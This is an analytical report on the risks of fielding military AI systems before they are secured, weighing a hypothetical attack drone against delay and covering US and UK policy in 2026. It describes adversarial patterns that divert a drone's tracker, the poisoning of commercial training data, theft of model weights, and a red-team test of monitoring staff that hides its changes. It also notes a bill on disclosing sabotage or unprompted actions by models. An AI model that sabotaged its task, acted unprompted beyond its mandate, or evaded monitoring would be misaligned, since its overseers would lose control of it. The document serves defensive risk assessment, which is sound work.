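The Pentagon could test its monitoring by having a red team disable one control on each of 20 randomly chosen systems, without warning the staff who watch the dashboards, and record how long they take to notice. If the staff caught all 20 failures within an hour, the Pentagon could be 95% confident that the chance of missing a similar failure for that long is below about 14%. The red team would also have to try to hide its changes, because a real intruder would.

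## Fielding a system below the required level

A commander may want a system before it has reached its required level. Suppose testers divert system C, the attack drone, with a painted pattern that an enemy could design after studying a wrecked drone. Engineers need six months to retrain the tracker and fit a processor that keeps the model secret. A unit at the front is losing soldiers every week and asks for the drones as they are.

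### The case for going ahead

Delay causes harm that is harder to see than the harm from a hijacked drone. If C would save ten soldiers a month, a six-month delay would lead to sixty deaths, and no investigation will trace them to the official who asked for more work. The required level exists to prevent harm, so an official's comparison is incomplete if it ignores the harm from waiting.

The enemy is also fielding AI. If its drones can already find targets at night, a perfectly secured C that arrives next year may come too late to hold the position. This is a reason to field C before it is fully secured only if C would offset the enemy's advantage. If C cannot find targets at night, the enemy's progress is a reason to build a different system.

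Finally, fielding C will reveal problems that no tester imagined, because troops will fly it in sleet, with cracked lenses and low batteries. But the owners will mostly learn about failures that happen often, and they won't learn about an attack that the enemy is saving for its main assault. The enemy will also learn from drones that crash on its side of the line.

### The January 2026 memorandum

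The Department of War (2026) adopted the case for speed in an AI strategy that Secretary Hegseth signed on 9 January. The strategy's central judgement is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that a model does what its developers and users intend, but Hegseth does not define the word. The sentence also does not mention enemy attacks, so it does not literally rank speed above security.

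Hegseth comes closer in other passages. He says the department must eliminate "blockers", including authorisations to operate, testing and certification, where they delay rapid experimentation and fielding. Officials must approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement not set by statute. The department's AI office must get the latest commercial models to troops within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion.

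The 30-day target would be tight for system A, the supply assistant. If its owners need three weeks to repeat their tests for hidden instructions, they have nine days left to fix whatever they find.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability or performance. This objection is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also orders measures of each system's effect on the mission. But the measures ordered in the unclassified text cover deployment speed, cycle time, usage, mission impact and model "objectivity", not security, and officials who must report on speed every month will tend to focus on it.

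Hegseth's strategy does address security. It calls for secure data centres and "rapid and secure" development of AI agents, and it releases data only within security guidelines. But it gives no estimate of either risk and applies one answer to everything from office software to weapons. Speed may well be right for A, because clerks check the drafts and the unit can switch it off. For C, somebody would have to show that speed is right. Section 1513 directs the department to weigh the drawbacks of delay against the benefits of security, but the memorandum decides in favour of speed before anyone has made that comparison. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive Section 1513, because it is a statute.

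### The case against

An insecure system may fail on the day its users need it most. C might destroy lorries without trouble for months, so the unit might send its anti-tank teams elsewhere. If the enemy then used the pattern for the first time during an assault, the unit would have neither working drones nor anti-tank teams, and would be worse off than if it had never received C.

Fielding a system early can also take longer overall. In its guide, the Joint Staff describes programmes that bought expensive new technology, found it insecure and had to redesign it, which raised costs and delayed the version that could survive an attack. Some weaknesses were so expensive to fix that commanders had to accept them. The Joint Staff concludes that a system nobody can reasonably expect to survive has no operational use, however quickly it arrives. That conclusion goes too far for a unit in danger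 of losing its position this week, since a drone that works for a month may be all it needs. The argument is stronger against buying a thousand drones for the next ten years.

The Joint Staff also disputes that speed requires skipping the analysis. Fast-track programmes usually buy mature technology, whose weaknesses are already partly known. A sponsor can ask suppliers how their products would meet each of the ten survivability attributes and use the answers to make a rough early estimate of the risk.

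As more units adopt a system, a shared flaw becomes more valuable to the enemy and a successful attack does more harm. A state laboratory may have higher priorities than studying C when only fifty drones are at the front, but once there are a thousand, defeating C could expose a whole sector of the front.

### Are civilian AI firms weakening military standards?

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody must act. Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that civilian AI practice is weakening the thresholds armed forces apply. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

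Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later developed methods for analysing the risks of nuclear power. Starr held that experts should estimate a risk and that society, through its institutions, should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year. Because he did this during an arms race with the Soviet Union, Khlaaf and Myers West reject the idea that competition with China leaves no time to agree on limits.

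Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI has no such limits, so the companies that sell it have set their own. In traditional engineering, a safety case is an argument that a system meets a limit already set for a particular use. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses safety cases to set the target. A developer who works this way could choose a target that its product already meets. They also object that general capability tests cannot show that a model is fit for a specific military task. Officials who see familiar terms such as "safety case" may then approve a system because they believe it meets defence standards.

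The paper's security argument is that armed forces are adopting commercial models without separating them from the civilian versions. Someone who poisons a commercial product's training data, or steals its weights, may gain a way into the military system built on it. A has this exposure. The argument does not depend on the paper's doubts about how capable AI is, because a highly capable model can have the same supply chain as a poor one.

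One reply is that the old thresholds are the wrong test, because a commander has to choose between C and whatever the unit would use without it, and both carry risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, allows this kind of comparison by letting a project argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces.

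Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Suppose tired analysts miss 5% of trucks and system B, the vehicle classifier, misses 2%. B is better on average, but an enemy with a stolen copy might be able to choose which trucks it misses. That is a good reason to distrust a comparison of averages but a weaker reason to abandon comparison, since testers could set the same determined opponent against both the analysts and B and see which does worse.

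A second reply is that it may be impossible to demonstrate that a system meets traditional thresholds. The strictest level in the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure, and even those trials would not show how the system performs against an enemy who searches for ways to make it fail. Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that a system that cannot meet the standard should not be used for the job. JSP 936 partly supports that answer, because it forbids the use of AI where the uncertainty in the evidence itself presents too much risk.

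The paper documents looser vocabulary and the absence of agreed limits. It does not measure how much risk armed forces accepted before and after they adopted commercial AI, so the size of any weakening is unknown. Its account of who is responsible also needs adjusting, because in January 2026 it was a cabinet secretary, Pete Hegseth, rather than a laboratory, who declared that slowness was the greater risk. He did not set a threshold either.

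### Three choices for C

The unit that wants C can get it in full now, wait six months for it, or get it now with restrictions. The numbers in this comparison are invented.

A thousand drones in full use save ten soldiers a month. The flaw would let the enemy defeat the fleet once, during an assault, which would kill 200 people. The chance that this happens before the engineers fix the flaw is p.

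If the unit gets all the drones now, it saves 60 lives in six months. The engineers then recall the fleet for a month to fit the new processor, and ten more people die that month than if the unit had waited for finished drones. The net gain over waiting is 50 − 200p lives.

Under restricted use, the unit gets only a hundred drones, flies them over open ground, and keeps its anti-tank teams in place. This saves four lives a month, or 24 in all, and a successful attack kills 20 people instead of 200. The factory builds the other nine hundred drones with the new processor, so there is no gap due to a recall. The net gain over waiting is 24 − 20p lives.

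The table gives the expected number of lives saved compared with waiting:

| Chance of a successful attack within six months | Full use now | Restricted use now | Wait six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | −30 | 16 | 0 |

Full use is best if p is below about 14%, and restricted use is best above that. Full use becomes worse than waiting once p passes 25%.

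The chance of attack, p, decides the result because planners know least about it. They can estimate the lives saved by looking at units that already have similar drones, perhaps to within a factor of two. If C saved only half as many lives, restricted use would become better at a p of 7% instead of 14%. But reasonable people could put p anywhere from 2% to 50%, which covers every row of the table.

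The choice also changes p. A thousand drones leave more wrecks for the enemy to study and give it a stronger motive. If p were 10% under restricted use and 30% under full use, restricted use would save 22 lives and full use would lose ten. An official who used the same p for both would be biased towards full use.

Waiting is the worst option in every row except the last, where full use is worse, but this ranking depends on the unit following the restrictions. If the unit sent its anti-tank teams away anyway, an attack could again kill 200 people. Restricted use would then gain only 24 − 200p, which is worse than waiting once p exceeds 12%. The table also omits what the enemy might learn from the first hundred drones about defeating the repaired version.

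### Making restrictions hold

JSP 936 requires measures that keep an AI system's behaviour within bounds, such as limits on place, time and function. C could be restricted to flying in a strip of open country, by day, and against vehicles that its operator has already identified. An independent device that brings the drone down at the boundary is a stronger restriction than an order to stay inside the strip, which a unit under attack will be tempted to break.

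Limits on how much a unit depends on the system are harder to enforce because no device can stop a commander from moving the anti-tank teams. The official who approves restricted use could make keeping those teams a written condition of approval and have someone outside the unit check each month that they are still there.

Restrictions are also suitable for the other systems. B could run while analysts continue to watch all the video themselves, so its owners learn how it performs in real weather before anyone depends on it. A could start with catalogues and old orders and get access to suppliers' e-mails later.

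Staged use means relaxing the limits step by step. C's owners might allow a hundred drones now, three hundred once the retrained tracker has passed its flight tests against patterned vehicles, and the full thousand only with the new processor. They should write down the condition for each step before the first drone flies, because a popular system creates pressure to treat any good news as enough to move to the next step. The permission should also expire on a fixed date. Otherwise the temporary exception lasts until somebody has the time and courage to end it, and the engineers may move to other projects before then.

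Somebody must also be able to withdraw a system after fielding it. JSP 936 requires staff to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and to keep it out until it has been reviewed at the right level. It also requires them to halt the system safely, which for C means having other defences ready first.

### Who may accept residual risk

In the United States, several people share the decision. The authorising official decides whether the system may operate. Under the Joint Staff guide, this official should ask whether the programme has reached an acceptable level of risk or "could reasonably be expected to" reach one. Under the second half of that test, the official could authorise an unfinished C with a credible repair plan.

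Separately, if the system's risk category is lower than the threat tier of its expected attackers, the sponsor must state in the requirements document that it acknowledges and accepts the risk. For C, a category of 3 against tier 4 attackers would require this statement. The system's owner must also accept every known unmitigated risk and tell the combatant command, the headquarters that would use the system in combat, so that it can judge how these risks affect its plans. The guide suggests that the command should then decide whether the repair plan is acceptable, and that the Pentagon's central staff should settle any dispute.

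Written acceptance makes it hard for an official to claim later that nobody knew about the risks, but the rule has two gaps. The sponsor's statement compares the category with the threat, so a system that has the right category on paper but does poorly in tests would not trigger it. And an owner can accept only known risks, so a programme that does little testing gives its owner few to accept. An official who sees a short list of risks should ask how thoroughly the system was tested. The rule's coverage is also less certain now that each service runs its own requirements process.

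In Britain, riskier military uses of AI need approval at a more senior level. Under JSP 936, each use gets a risk rating that combines impact and likelihood. Uses rated "critical" go to the Ministry of Defence's Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. Those rated "major" go to a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments. The individual service or organisation can approve "moderate" and "minor" uses itself.

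The rating measures ethical risk, including security, bias and human responsibility. Poor security therefore raises the approval level only as far as it raises the overall rating.

JSP 936 recommends basing the level of approval on residual risk, assuming that the controls are "in place and working as intended". Projects that underestimate their risk are therefore less likely to reach a senior official. Suppose B's team expects analysts to check unflagged frames and rates the risk as moderate, so the Army can approve B itself. If the team admitted that busy analysts may skip the checks, the rating might be major and the decision would go higher. Counting only tested controls would reduce this problem.

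JSP 936 does not require every project to comply at once. Its cover note calls the policy an "aiming point" and tells teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. When a system moves from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk afresh. This prevents a developer from handing over a weakness without telling anyone, but it comes late, when the drones may already be on their way to the front.

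### Who bears the risk

The official who approves C will probably never stand near one. A bad decision may end the official's career, but it may kill soldiers, allies and civilians. The official's incentives can distort the decision in either direction. An official whose superiors count late deliveries will approve too much, and one who fears blame for a hacked drone, but not for troops who died waiting, will approve too little. Recording the expected harm from both delay and attack would at least make either error visible.

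Soldiers accept danger as part of their job, but they can reduce it only if they know about it. C's operators need to be told that a patterned vehicle may divert the tracker, so that they can avoid targets near friendly forces. JSP 936 requires teams to explain the system's operating context to operators as well as to risk owners. A commander who wants to keep the weakness secret from the enemy should still tell the people flying the drone.

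Allies may depend on C without having had any part in the decision. JSP 936 is stricter about the AI Britain receives from partners than about the AI it shares with them. When British forces use a partner's AI, the responsible officer "must" be satisfied that it meets British policy. When Britain shares its own, the officer "should", as far as possible, be satisfied that the partner will use it in line with that policy. Another rule requires models to come with information about their known weaknesses, which is the information an ally most needs. An allied battalion beside C's unit should also be able to plan for a night when the drones fail.

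Civilians cannot consent, and nobody can warn them without also warning the enemy. Suppose that 50 of the 200 people who would die in an attack on C are villagers. At a 5% chance of attack, full use now saves an expected 42.5 soldiers but leads to the deaths of an expected 2.5 villagers. The net total of 40 in the table doesn't show that one group gains and the other loses. If 5,000 people live in the area, each faces an extra risk of death of about one in 2,000 over six months, which is five times Starr's yearly limit for nuclear power.

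The peacetime limit does not apply directly, since the villagers may be in greater danger if the enemy breaks through. But it shows why looking only at a total is not enough. JSP 936 requires an assessment of the effects on each group, including civilians and the targets of an attack. An official could go further and set a separate limit on the risk to civilians that could not be exceeded even to save soldiers' lives. Flying C only over open ground would be one way to stay within it.

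### How the rules moved in 2026

American rules became looser for contractors in July, while members of Congress proposed new duties for the largest AI suppliers.

On 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, its cybersecurity certification for contractors, which was due to begin in November. The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) gives two main reasons: compliance costs were driving small firms away from defence work, and there were too few approved assessors to examine everyone by the deadline. A task force had 60 days to review the whole programme. Under a companion memo, contracting staff must remove the requirements for outside certification and higher-level government certification from new tenders, and from existing contracts at the next opportunity, according to Byte Back (2026).

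Contractors must still meet the same security standard, but the evidence they must provide has changed. The firm that trains C's tracker may now vouch for its own network, and a firm that wants the contract has a reason to rate its security generously. But the November deadline could have excluded well-protected firms only because no assessor was free to visit them.

The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses came from contractors who would have paid for the assessments, so they are better evidence about cost than about security. Federal News Network reported that the task force was still outlining short- and medium-term steps in late October.

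The October bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, comes from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It was a proposal when Vincent (2026) reported on it on 8 October in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose their security practices, who can access their model weights, and any past sabotage or unprompted actions by their models. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information was still accurate. They would also have to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it, and a serious vulnerability within seven days of recognising that it was serious.

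In June, Jackson proposed a related measure in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, an amendment to a House bill that is apparently the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. It would have the Secretary of Defense issue voluntary guidance within 180 days to help AI contractors reduce espionage and insider threats. Banks has also promoted mandatory reporting of insider threats as part of the defence bill, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmation that either measure has become law.

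The Senate bill would help A's authorising official more than C's. A's vendor could well exceed the $100 million threshold, and if it promptly reported stolen weights, the official could restrict A before an enemy had finished studying the model. A small firm that makes C's tracker could fall below the threshold and have no duty to report. The bill's reporting duties also wouldn't change who decides whether to field a weak system. Those officials would know more about the risk but would still have no fixed limit on how much of it they may accept.
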